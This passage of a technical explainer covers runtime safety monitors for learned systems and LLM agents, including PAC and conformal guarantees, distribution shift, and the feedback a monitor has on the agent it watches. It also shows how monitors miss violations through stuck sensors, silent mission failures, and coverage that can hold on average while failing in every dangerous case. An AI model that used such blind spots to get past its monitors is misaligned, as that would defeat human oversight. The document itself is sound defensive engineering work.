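$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad 0 \le t \le \varepsilon, \qquad x^{+} = x + f\,t, \qquad x^{+} \ge 0.$$

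If a tank holds 8 litres, has a maximum of 10, and can go up to four seconds between control decisions, the largest safe inflow is 0.5 litres per second. If a controller, perhaps a neural network, commands 0.8, the monitor can reject the command before the valve moves and substitute a safe one. In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that the system stays safe after such a correction, provided it then behaves as the model predicts.

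A wrong model of the water is harder to deal with. Suppose the controller asks for half a litre per second and the tank holds 10.6 litres four seconds later, because somebody has put a hose in it. The monitor detects the mismatch at the first possible measurement, but the tank has already overflowed. The 2018 proof covers a fallback that begins when the mismatch begins, which is before the monitor can detect it. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also need to assume a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Designers can then add a safety margin, for example by keeping the tank a litre below the maximum. Without the limit, the monitor can still detect deviations at the measurements and respond as early as possible, but it can't guarantee safety.

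The tank model also includes a time limit, which the kitchen constraint lacked. If the controller skips a decision and five seconds pass, the condition t ≤ ε fails and the monitor reports it. An expert could add a time limit to the kitchen rule too, so that "unsafe" cannot directly follow "on, in kitchen" if the two readings are less than ten minutes apart. The twelve-minute errand would then not violate any constraint.

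Real sensor readings would almost never satisfy x⁺ = x + ft exactly, so the 2018 method allows for measurement error and for a difference between the commanded and actual flow, within limits that engineers must supply. If these limits are too tight, the fallback controller keeps interrupting a healthy system, and if they're too loose, a slow leak can go undetected.

### What a forbidden transition proves

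If a forbidden transition appears in the readings, at least one of the monitor's inputs is wrong, but the transition alone isn't enough to tell which. A jump from "on, in kitchen" to "unsafe" has at least three possible explanations.

| Faulty input | What happened | Was there a danger? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The agent spent twelve minutes on a single action | Yes | Permit the jump or take readings more often |
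| Predicate | The home's clock jumped forward an hour just as the agent stepped out | No | Measure elapsed time with a timer that ignores clock changes |
| Missed observation | The network lost the readings from the first ten minutes | Yes | Mark the gap in the trace |

The wrong repair can make matters worse. If the clock is at fault and the expert permits the jump, the monitor will raise more alarms and the clock will still be wrong. An expert who drops a constraint after every contradiction will eventually have none left, but one who always blames the sensors will never discover a bad constraint. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues say that the assumption needs refining after an out-of-model verdict, which is right only if the observations are sound. Mitsch and Platzer leave diagnosing the causes to other work.

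Marking gaps helps separate lost readings from the other causes. The 2019 method accepts a blank observation, which records only that the system has moved on by one step. If the monitor receives "on, in kitchen", then a blank, then "unsafe", it can fill the blank with "away". The trace then fits a permitted run, and the monitor correctly returns "false". If the network drops the reading silently, the same errand produces an out-of-model verdict. For the other two causes, somebody has to look at evidence outside the abstract trace, such as the agent's log of when each action began and ended.

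A year without forbidden transitions doesn't confirm the constraints. The agent may never have run an errand as a single action lasting more than ten minutes. If 20 recorded moves out of the kitchen include no jump, the true rate of jumps could still be almost 14%, by the Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence. A faulty predicate, such as one that relies on a stove sensor stuck at "off", can also hide a forbidden transition.

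## What does a statistical guarantee about the monitor cover?

A predictive monitor uses probabilities estimated from recorded runs, so a different set of runs would have given slightly different estimates. Some monitors come with a statistical guarantee that bounds this sampling error.

### Probably approximately correct

ProbGuard's guarantee is of a kind that computer scientists call "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let p be the true probability that a run stays safe and p̂ the monitor's estimate. The guarantee is

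$$\Pr\left(|\hat{p} - p| \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the chance that the recorded runs were unusual enough to cause a larger one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, if engineers built 100 monitors from 100 separate sets of recordings, they could expect at least 95 to be within ten percentage points of the truth. They couldn't tell from the recordings which monitors had larger errors.

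An error of ten points is large when the alarm threshold is strict. If the monitor estimates a 92% chance of staying safe and θ is 0.9, it raises no alarm, but the true chance could be 82%. Only an estimate of 100% would establish a true chance of at least 90%. Reducing ε requires many more runs. For a single proportion, such as the share of runs that end safely, a standard bound on the number of runs is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With δ = 0.05, that gives 185 runs for ε = 0.1, 738 for ε = 0.05 and 18,445 for ε = 0.01.

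Wang, Wei and colleagues define the "true" probability p as the probability in an unknown "ground-truth" Markov chain over the chosen abstract states, and their proof assumes that such a chain exists. The states defined by the three stove predicates don't form a Markov chain, so more recordings only bring the estimate closer to an average over different errands.

That average depends on which situations the recordings contain. ProbGuard's learning algorithm samples inputs uniformly by default, though engineers can change this if they know how often each input occurs in practice. Bensalem and colleagues make the same dependence explicit by defining a learned component's failure rate so that each possible input is weighted by its probability in actual use. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile.

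Suppose a cooking task can begin in ten ways. One of them, a pan of hot oil, leads to the unsafe state 30% of the time, and each of the other nine does so 1% of the time. Uniform sampling gives an average risk of 3.9%. A family that fries food every second evening faces an average risk of 15.5%, and a larger uniform sample would not reveal the higher risk.

### How many runs ProbGuard needs

Wang, Wei and colleagues calculate the requirements for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

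| Setting | Method | What the guarantee covers | Runs required | Runs recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | Smoothing | A whole class of properties at once | 530 to 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Driving | Plain frequencies | Only the property that the monitor checks | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

With smoothing, the guarantee requires enough visits to every abstract state. If $n_i$ is the number of recorded visits to state i, $n_{ij}$ the number of moves from i to j, and |S| the number of states, the condition is

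$$n_i \ge (1.1\,B)^2 \cdot \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\cdot\left[\frac{1}{4} - \left(\max_j\left|\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}\right| - \frac{2}{3}\varepsilon\right)^2\right].$$

The conditioning number B measures how much a small error in one transition probability can grow by the time it reaches the risk estimate. It ranged from 1 to 481 for the household tasks and from 10 million to 100 million for driving. Because the formula squares B, even the lowest driving value requires more than 5 × 10¹⁵ visits to each state, which would take over 15 million years at ten readings a second.

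Driving has such a large B because the car almost never changes its abstract state. Suppose that in each control cycle a car has a 2-in-a-million chance of colliding and an 8-in-a-million chance of reaching its destination, and otherwise stays in the same state. One of the two must eventually happen, so the risk of collision is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the monitor estimates the chance of colliding in each cycle as 4 in a million instead, the risk becomes 4/(4 + 8), or 33%, so an error of 0.000002 raises the estimated risk by 13 percentage points. The same error would make no visible difference in a household chain where the two moves have probabilities of 20% and 80%.

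ProbGuard therefore uses plain frequencies for driving, which removes B from the requirement. The weaker guarantee depends on the assumption that any transition missing from the recordings is impossible.

The 30 recorded runs are too few for the PAC guarantee in either setting. The paper acknowledges this and explains that the aim was to test whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data. The test results are therefore evidence about the scenarios tried, but the PAC guarantee doesn't apply to them. With 30 runs, the standard bound for a single proportion gives an error of up to 25 percentage points, instead of ten.

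Thirty runs without a violation are also weak evidence of safety. At 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also applies to tests of a single predicate, only limits the true violation rate to at most 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. Lowering that limit below 5% would take 59 runs without a violation, and lowering it below 0.1% would take 2,995. A violation that happens in 5% of runs has a 21% chance of never appearing in the 30. A monitor that estimates risk from plain frequencies would then put the risk of that violation at zero and never warn about it.

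### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming a Markov chain. It takes any program that makes predictions, measures how wrong the program was on recorded runs, and uses those errors to set a safety margin. For the stove, it could work as follows:

1. Four minutes into an errand, a trained predictor estimates how much time will be left before the ten-minute limit when the agent gets back.
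2. An engineer tries the predictor on K recorded errands that it was not trained on. Each errand gets a calibration score, which is the predicted time left minus the actual time left. A high score means that the predictor was too optimistic.
3. The engineer chooses a target coverage c, sorts the scores and takes the one at position ⌈(K + 1)c⌉, counting from the smallest (the brackets mean "round up"). This score is the quantile, C.
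4. During a new errand, the monitor subtracts C from the prediction and warns unless the result is above zero.

With 99 recorded errands and a target of 90%, C is the 90th smallest score. Suppose C is 1.5 minutes. If the predicted return leaves 2.5 minutes, the monitor subtracts 1.5, gets 1.0 and gives no warning. If the predicted return leaves only one minute, the result is −0.5 and the monitor warns.

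If the new errand comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, there is at least a 90% probability that the actual time left will be no less than the adjusted prediction. This probability is called the coverage. The guarantee holds even for a poor predictor, but its larger errors make C larger, so the monitor warns more often.

The method needs only nine runs for a 90% target, because the 90% is partly an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded. With 30 runs, C is the 28th smallest score. The real coverage will be below 90% in about 41% of sets of 30 runs, and below 80% in about 4%. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident of reaching 90% with the set at hand must instead set C to the largest of the 30 scores. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets its thresholds this stricter way.

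Coverage is also an average over situations. Suppose again that 90% of errands are short and 10% are long. A predictor that is right about every short errand and too optimistic about every long one still has 90% coverage, so the guarantee can hold while the monitor fails on all the dangerous errands. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues suggest scaling the margin by a second predictor's estimate of the likely error. This helps if the second predictor estimates larger errors for long errands, but the guarantee is still an average over all errands.

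Even with 90% coverage, the agent can be safe less than 90% of the time when the monitor is silent. Suppose the monitor warns on 80 of every 100 errands and stays silent on 20. Coverage allows ten wrong predictions per 100 errands. If all ten occur among the 20 silent errands, half of those errands will end in a violation.

Coverage measures how often the prediction fails, but not by how much. An agent that comes back ten seconds late counts the same as one that stays out for an hour. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) argues that a monitor needs to control the severity of violations as well as their frequency. The guarantee also applies only to a single prediction at a fixed moment. If the monitor makes a new prediction every minute, each can have 90% coverage while the chance that at least one is wrong during an errand is much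 higher than 10%.

### When conditions change

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the new runs come from different conditions, a problem called distribution shift. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) restore the guarantee in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* by requiring a declared limit on the shift. One way to measure the shift is total variation, the largest change in any event's probability.

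Write d for the limit. If d is 0.05, no event can become more than five percentage points more likely. An engineer who wants 90% coverage can therefore aim for 95% on the recorded runs. A score above the margin then had at most a 5% chance during calibration, so it has at most a 10% chance in use. The position of the quantile changes from ⌈(K + 1)c⌉ to

$$\lceil (K+1)(c+d) \rceil.$$

With 99 recorded errands, the engineer takes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. If d reaches 0.1, the formula requires the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so no finite margin is enough and the monitor has to warn every time. Ordinary changes can shift d this far. If a family starts parking further away and the share of long errands rises from 10% to 30%, d is 0.2, which rules out a 90% target however many runs the engineer has recorded.

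Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. They added more random noise to the altitude in the test flights than in the calibration flights, and only the robust version reached its coverage target. They also tested a simulated robot arm after shifting the range of its box's starting positions by one centimetre. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to swarms of drones.

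*Green SARC* (2026), which covers cost limits for AI agents, tested an adaptive method that adjusts the margin during use instead of relying on a declared limit. It calibrated the method on short conversations and tested it on long ones.

| Test | What changed | Target coverage | Standard method | Adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 altitude | Noise rose from 3 to 3.5 feet | 80% | Below target | Reached target |
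| Five drones | Reference speed fell from 6 to 5.9 | 80% | Below target | Above target |
| Five drones, with three different predictors | Same change | 70% | – | 78%, 69% and 87% |
| Agent costs | Conversations became longer | 90% | 98.8% | 90.0% |

The 69% is not a concern because, with only 100 test runs, falling one point below the target could easily be chance. Another version of the drone monitor shows an operator which predicate is likely to fail, and when. Its coverage was 100% with all three predictors against a target of 70%, so it was far more cautious than it needed to be. The standard method in the cost test was also too cautious after the shift and would have rejected work needlessly.

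The F-16, robot and drone experiments tested small changes, and the researchers estimated d by comparing calibration runs with runs from the changed system, which an engineer doesn't have before deployment. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is often unknown beforehand and suggest treating it as a setting for how cautious the monitor should be. That is reasonable, but the coverage guarantee then depends on a guess. The robot experiment also left out runs where the arm failed to place the box, so it provides no evidence about those failures.

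If only the mix of situations has changed, an engineer can reweight the recorded runs to match the new mix. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies this approach to temporal-logic formulas. For the family that parks further away, each long errand would count three times as much as before and each short one slightly less. Reweighting works only if the agent's behavior on each kind of errand has not changed.

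Adaptive conformal inference, the method in the cost test, doesn't need a limit on the shift. It starts with an allowed miss rate, such as 10%, and updates it after every prediction:

$$a_{t+1} = a_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - \mathrm{miss}_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the current allowed rate, and $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last prediction was too optimistic and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.02, the value in *Green SARC*, each miss lowers the allowed rate by 1.8 points and each correct prediction raises it by 0.2. Six misses in a row push the rate below zero, and the monitor then warns every time until correct predictions bring the rate back up.

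According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), the method controls long-run average coverage for any sequence of data. But it adjusts only after a miss, and in a kitchen some misses would be real violations.

### When the learned system is updated

An update to the language model can change how an agent behaves in the same situation. ProbGuard's household recordings came from an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor's Markov chain does not change during use, so if the developer switches to another model, the monitor keeps predicting the old agent's behaviour. An agent running on a newer model might return to the stove sooner, which would cause needless warnings. It might also take on more tasks at once and leave the kitchen more often, which would make the risk estimates too low.

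The PAC guarantee covers only the agent that produced the recordings. Reweighting the old runs won't extend it to an updated agent, because they don't contain the new agent's behaviour. The developer needs new runs after every update. For household tasks, that means at least 530 runs per task, or at least 10,600 for twenty tasks.

An adaptive monitor can recover without new recordings, but it takes time. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) tracked forecasts of evaluation scores for AI agents around a new release of Windsurf, a coding tool. The adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and took 48 hours to settle, while fixed-width intervals lost coverage. A few bad evaluation scores during those two days are tolerable for a forecaster, but a household would do better to test a new cooking agent in simulation before using it.

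### When the monitor changes the behaviour it predicts

ProbGuard learns from recordings of an agent running without intervention, then uses what it has learned to intervene. In its household tests, 40.63% of runs were unsafe without the monitor, compared with 14.07% when the monitor added warnings to the agent's prompt at θ = 0.9. This intended reduction also means that the agent no longer behaves as it did in the recordings.

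The change is large for robust conformal prediction. The probability of an unsafe run fell by almost 27 percentage points, so the total variation distance is at least that large. If an engineer calibrated a monitor on the uninterrupted runs, the method could not guarantee even 80% coverage for the warned agent.

The old recordings are still the right ones for the first warning, because that warning should depend on what will happen if the monitor does nothing. But suppose the agent reads the warning and starts walking back to the kitchen. The abstract state is still "stove on, agent away", so the monitor computes the same risk as before and warns again, although the agent is already correcting its mistake.

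Updating the chain with monitored runs can increase the risk. Suppose 20 of every 100 errands end in the unsafe state. The monitor estimates an 80% chance of staying safe and, at θ = 0.9, warns every time. The warnings reduce the number of errands that end in the unsafe state to five of the next 100. An engineer then relearns the chain from those 100 runs. The estimate rises to 95%, so the monitor stops warning and the risk returns to 20%.

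Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study a similar circular dependence between a self-driving car and a pedestrian in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. The car's planner keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. If a smaller radius is enough on recorded data, the car can drive closer, but the pedestrian may react to the closer car, and the smaller radius may no longer be safe.

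Their solution is to change the car's plan in stages. The car starts with a radius that engineers know to be safe, such as two metres, and repeats the same plan many times. Conformal prediction then gives a radius for the pedestrian's behaviour under that plan. Before the car changes its plan, the method adds an allowance for how far the pedestrian might react:

$$\text{next radius} = \text{calibrated radius} + \beta \times \text{size of the change in the plan}.$$

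If the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres, β is 0.5 and the planned acceleration changes by at most 0.4 metres per second squared, the next radius is 1.4 metres. The car then collects new data under the new plan and repeats the process. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report that the safety guarantees held in case studies of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter.

The method depends on β, which comes from assumed limits on how strongly the pedestrian and the car respond to changes. Engineers may be able to justify such limits for physical movement, since there is a limit to how fast a person can step aside. Justifying them for a language-model agent is much harder, because one extra sentence in the prompt can change the whole plan.

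An engineer can still avoid mixing the two kinds of behaviour by adding a predicate such as *warned*, which would separate runs with a warning from runs without one. This could as much as double the number of abstract states, and it would require a new set of recordings. If the monitor halts the agent instead of warning it, the run ends before anyone can learn whether the agent would have turned back in time. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers a safety override when it predicts a violation, and the override hides the outcome in the same way. An adaptive method can't count such a prediction as right or wrong, so engineers have to let the simulated agent continue and see what happens to the pot.

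## Which of its assumptions can the monitor check for itself?

A monitor computes its verdict only from the trace. So if two worlds produce the same trace, it must give the same verdict in both, even if only one is unsafe.

Suppose the stove sensor sticks at "off" and the agent goes out for twenty minutes. If the burner is lit, the pot boils dry, but the monitor reads "stove off, agent out, time past ten minutes" and reports no violation, just as it would if the burner were cold.

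A more sophisticated monitor of the same trace couldn't tell the two kitchens apart either. A predictive monitor could raise its risk estimate to allow for faulty sensors, but it would raise it by the same amount in both. Someone has to add an observation that differs between them, such as the temperature of the pot.

Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues describe a similar problem with drones in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*. Planning software can guarantee that a drone will complete its mission if certain assumptions hold. If one of them fails, the result may be what the researchers call a silent mission failure, in which the mission fails but the user believes it succeeded.

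On a search flight, for example, the plan assumes that each photograph covers its whole zone. The drone can't measure coverage directly, so the monitor checks its position and tilt instead. While the camera is working, the drone must be near its target point, and its roll and pitch must each stay below about three degrees. This catches a photograph taken when a gust of wind moves or tilts the drone too far. It doesn't catch one taken through a dirty lens, because dirt doesn't affect the drone's position or tilt.

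### What observations can refute

Observations can refute an assumption only if the assumption rules out some traces. They can rarely confirm it, because a trace that fits the assumption could usually also occur when the assumption is false.

| Assumption | Can the monitor's observations refute it? | Can anything confirm it? | Outside evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property covers every harm | No, since an unlisted harm doesn't count as a violation | No, though human review can find omissions | Hazard analysis, accident reports |
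| The predicates are accurate | Sometimes, if two readings contradict each other | Tests can limit the error rate under the test conditions | A second sensor, labelled examples |
| The abstraction keeps what matters | Partly, if the next state depends on earlier ones | No, except for a system with a known model | Full logs that include the omitted variables |
| The transition constraints are true | Yes, if a forbidden transition appears and the monitor has an out-of-model verdict | Sometimes, from physics or a proof about the software | Action logs, physical limits, timing |
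| Behaviour has not changed | Yes, after enough runs | Only for the period already observed | Version records, new runs after each update |
| The monitor's code is correct | Rarely | Yes, a proof can show that the code implements the formula | The proof, and trust in the tools that checked it |

Even when an assumption is marked "yes" in the second column, the monitor can detect a change too late. When the household starts parking further away, long errands rise from 10% to 30% of the total, and errands lasting more than five minutes rise from 14.5% to 33.5%. A monitor that reports a change whenever at least six of the last 20 errands took more than five minutes has a 71% chance of detecting this one in the first 20 errands after it happens, and about a 6% chance of a false report in any 20 errands before it. But at the new average risk of 19.4%, about four of those first 20 errands would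 end in the unsafe state if nobody intervened.

### Testing the Markov assumption

If the Markov assumption holds for "stove on, agent away", earlier readings shouldn't help predict what happens next. An agent that has just left the kitchen should be as likely to be back at the next reading as one that was already away. Suppose the monitor takes a reading every 30 seconds and records 100 errands, all of which end in time:

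| Previous reading | Back at the next reading | Still away | Share back |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Already away | 50 | 200 | 20% |

A chi-squared test compares these counts with those expected if the previous reading made no difference. Here the statistic is 31.5. It would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time if the assumption were true, so the test rejects the assumption. With ten errands in the same proportions, the statistic is 3.15 and the test doesn't reject the assumption, even though the agent behaves the same.

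Testing further back takes much more data, because a few dozen runs would contain almost no examples of many of the 216 possible three-reading histories. With millions of readings, however, the test will reject the assumption over differences too small to affect any alarm. A more useful check is to calculate the risk with and without the extra history and see whether the monitor's decision changes.

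Some omitted variables cannot be detected from the trace. Suppose the monitor reads the state only before and after each errand, and the agent's destination is independent of its previous errands. The record then looks like a series of independent draws with a 7.8% risk. These abstract states do form a Markov chain, so the record would pass any test of the Markov assumption. The risk is still 2% for a short errand and 60% for a long one, but the monitor could detect this difference only with a log of destinations.

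### Combining doubts about several assumptions

Engineers can sometimes prove before deployment that a neural controller is safe, provided that certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate during operation how likely it is that those assumptions hold. Their method has three steps:

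1. Prove the system safe under explicit assumptions, and write down how they combine, for example "A₁ and A₂".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a probability, and calibrate it on recorded runs. Among the moments when a well-calibrated monitor outputs 0.8, the assumption holds 80% of the time.
3. Combine the outputs into one level of confidence that the safety proof applies.

The simplest way to combine the outputs for two assumptions that must both hold is to multiply them. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. An equally weighted average gives 0.85, but it is clearly flawed because it would still give 0.5 if one assumption were certainly false and the other certainly true, while the product would be zero.

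Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. In the second, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, with a 33% chance that one of its fins would stick. Each system had two monitors. One estimated whether the starting conditions or present position lay within the range covered by the proof, and the other tested whether the latest observations (six for the car, four for the underwater vehicle) could have come from the assumed model.

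The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. Ranking is the chance that the monitor gives a safe case higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between the monitor's confidence and how often the system was safe.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
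| Range covered by the proof | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Fit with the model | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Product squared | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination ranked cases better than either monitor alone, but calibration did not always improve. The Bayesian estimate had the largest calibration error in the car test. Both the Bayesian estimate and logistic regression also need recordings of the two monitors together, while the other methods let engineers develop each monitor separately.

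Overconfidence is the more dangerous error. In its worst confidence band, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems. When the researchers recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence, the product became cautious throughout on the underwater vehicle but hardly changed on the car. On the car, the model-fit monitor became more cautious on average but less so in its most confident predictions. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor for early warning and not for the final decision about safety.

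The method itself assumes that the safety proof is correct and that breaking the proof's assumptions usually leads to failure. The second held in the tests, where the car succeeded in only 18% of the cases in which an assumption failed, and the vehicle stayed safe in 6%. The theorems also treat the assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known. How much this matters depends on the formula. If both assumptions must hold, a shared cause of failure makes the product of their confidences too low, which is the safe direction. If one working sensor out of two is enough, outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.98 under independence, but only 0.9 if the weaker sensor never works when the better one has failed.

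Calibration also needs recordings that show whether each assumption held, and these are easier to get from a simulator than from a real kitchen. If none of the recordings includes a stuck sensor, the combined monitor may report high confidence when a sensor is stuck and the pot is boiling dry.

Ruchkin and colleagues set a longer-term goal of monitoring the assumptions that other monitors make. In their 2026 research agenda, Zheng, Ruchkin and others addressed the earlier step of finding missing assumptions.

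### How wrong can perception be?

Engineers can also work out which perception errors the rest of the system can tolerate. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees from it.

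The analysis leaves out the camera and the network. It models only the controller and the plane's movement, and lets the estimates take any values, however wrong. A program then finds the sequences that could lead to a violation and works backwards to the last estimate that could have prevented it. What remains is the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on perception that still guarantees safety. If A is that assumption, M₁ the controller and plane, M₂ the camera and network, and P the safety property, then

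$$M_2 \text{ satisfies } A \iff M_1 \text{ and } M_2 \text{ together satisfy } P.$$

In the coarsest version, the plane can be left of centre, in the centre or right of centre, and can head left, straight or right. Suppose it starts in the centre, heading straight. If the network wrongly reports "left of centre, heading right", the error does no harm, because the controller goes straight for both the reported state and the true one. If it reports "left of centre, heading straight", the controller turns right, and the plane is now right of centre and heading right. The next estimate must make the controller turn left, since any other command would break one of the safety rules. Three of the nine possible estimates lead to a left turn, and only one of those three is correct.

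The assumption above uses the plane's true position, which a monitor usually can't observe. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a stricter version that uses only the network's estimates. It allows a sequence of estimates only if the plane would stay safe in every case the model permits. This is one way to handle identical traces, since the monitor treats a trace as unsafe if it could come from either a safe world or an unsafe one. This policy would be useless for a stove sensor that might be stuck, because the monitor would have to forbid every long errand.

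The stricter monitor is much smaller than the model of the controller and plane. With nine possible estimates, the monitor has 7 states and the model has 99. With 303 possible estimates, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the program took 82 seconds to generate the monitor.

However, this caution can lead to frequent stops. The researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used them to estimate the probability that the monitor would stop the plane. It approached 100% as the journey got longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In one printed set of error rates, the network reports "heading left" 30.4% of the time when the plane is heading straight, and the controller usually responds by turning right. These rates imply about an 8% chance of a stop within the first two estimates.

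The guarantee holds however wrong the network is, provided the plane's starting position and its response to each command match the model. A crosswind or a burst tyre could make the plane respond differently. The model also divides continuous positions into a few zones, so engineers must justify that abstraction too. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest also using the derived conditions to test and train networks, and report that their industrial partner was using the conditions to write requirements.

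### What a proof about the monitor settles

Of the assumptions in the table, the correctness of the monitor's code is the one that a proof can settle most completely. For a monitor program m and a formula φ, the claim is

$$m(\sigma) = \mathrm{verdict}_{\varphi}(\sigma) \quad \text{for every finite trace } \sigma.$$

Unlike testing, a proof covers every trace, including rare ones that no recording contains. Engineers can prove an existing program correct or use a tool that generates correct code from the formula. For monitors written in Lola, the language Gorostiaga and colleagues use, a program can also calculate beforehand how much memory a monitor will need, however long the flight lasts.

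A proof assumes that the formula and the sensor readings are correct. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues report a fault in the drone software ArduPilot, in which the speeds along two axes each stayed within the limit while the drone's actual speed exceeded it. With a limit of 10 metres per second, for example, a drone moving at 8 along each axis would pass such a check, though its actual speed would be 11.3. A proof that the code correctly checks each axis would succeed without exposing the mistake.

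The proof can also go wrong, for instance because of an error in the proof tool. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, lists such hazards and proposes how much weight an assessor should give each one. The result is a probability that the software is imperfect, which Rushby and Littlewood use to estimate how much a monitor reduces risk.

### Multiplying two probabilities

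Suppose a system fails on one occasion in 1,000, and its monitor gives a wrong verdict on one occasion in 100. If these errors are independent, they occur together on one occasion in 100,000. But the same difficult situations may cause both errors, and if the monitor is wrong every time the system fails, they occur together on one occasion in 1,000.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show that multiplication is justified for a different pair of probabilities. Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a complex protection system of about 100,000 lines of code had a much simpler hard-wired backup. Nobody could plausibly claim that the complex system was free of faults, but the backup might be. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail, however long it operates.

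Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex system fails on a given occasion, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple one is imperfect. An undetected failure requires both:

$$\Pr(\text{undetected failure}) \le \Pr(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

The two probabilities can be multiplied because perfection is a property of the whole program and does not vary from one occasion to the next. Once both are known, learning that B contains a fault does not change the probability that A will fail on a given occasion. The bound is conservative because it counts an imperfect B as failing whenever A fails.

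In Littlewood and Rushby's example, $p_A$ is 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ is 1 in 100, so their product is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby then add C, the probability of a fault that affects both channels, such as a mistake in their shared requirements. If C is also 1 in 100,000, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels to 1 in 10,000 would cut the product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because C has not changed.

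Shared sensors have the same effect. Suppose an agent's own mistakes endanger the kitchen on 9 errands in 1,000, and a stuck stove sensor misleads both the agent and the monitor on one more. If the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound on undetected danger is

$$0.001 + 0.009 \times 0.01 = 0.00109.$$

The monitor reduces the number of dangerous errands from 10 in 1,000 to about 1.1. Even a perfect monitor couldn't reduce it below 1 without another sensor.

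A monitor can miss a failure when its requirements contain the same mistake as those of the system it monitors. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although there was fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both control computers had failed. The requirements for the control computers and the warning computer shared the same flawed idea of a healthy computer. Littlewood and Rushby recommend deriving the property a monitor checks from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, for example that fuel must be properly distributed among the tanks. Checking that property could have triggered an alarm much earlier in the flight.

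A monitor that meets its specification perfectly can also cause danger if the specification checks the wrong property. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. As specified, the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

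For learned systems, the main restriction is that the monitor must have a realistic chance of being perfect. A short program that compares a valve reading with a clock may qualify. A neural network that misses 5% of pedestrians is known to be imperfect, so its $p_B$ is 1 and it gets no credit under the formula. The same applies to a predictive monitor expected to miss some violations. Littlewood and Rushby similarly argue that how well a property matches the event it stands for varies between occasions, so assessors have to measure the reliability of that match and can't count it as part of the monitor's perfection.

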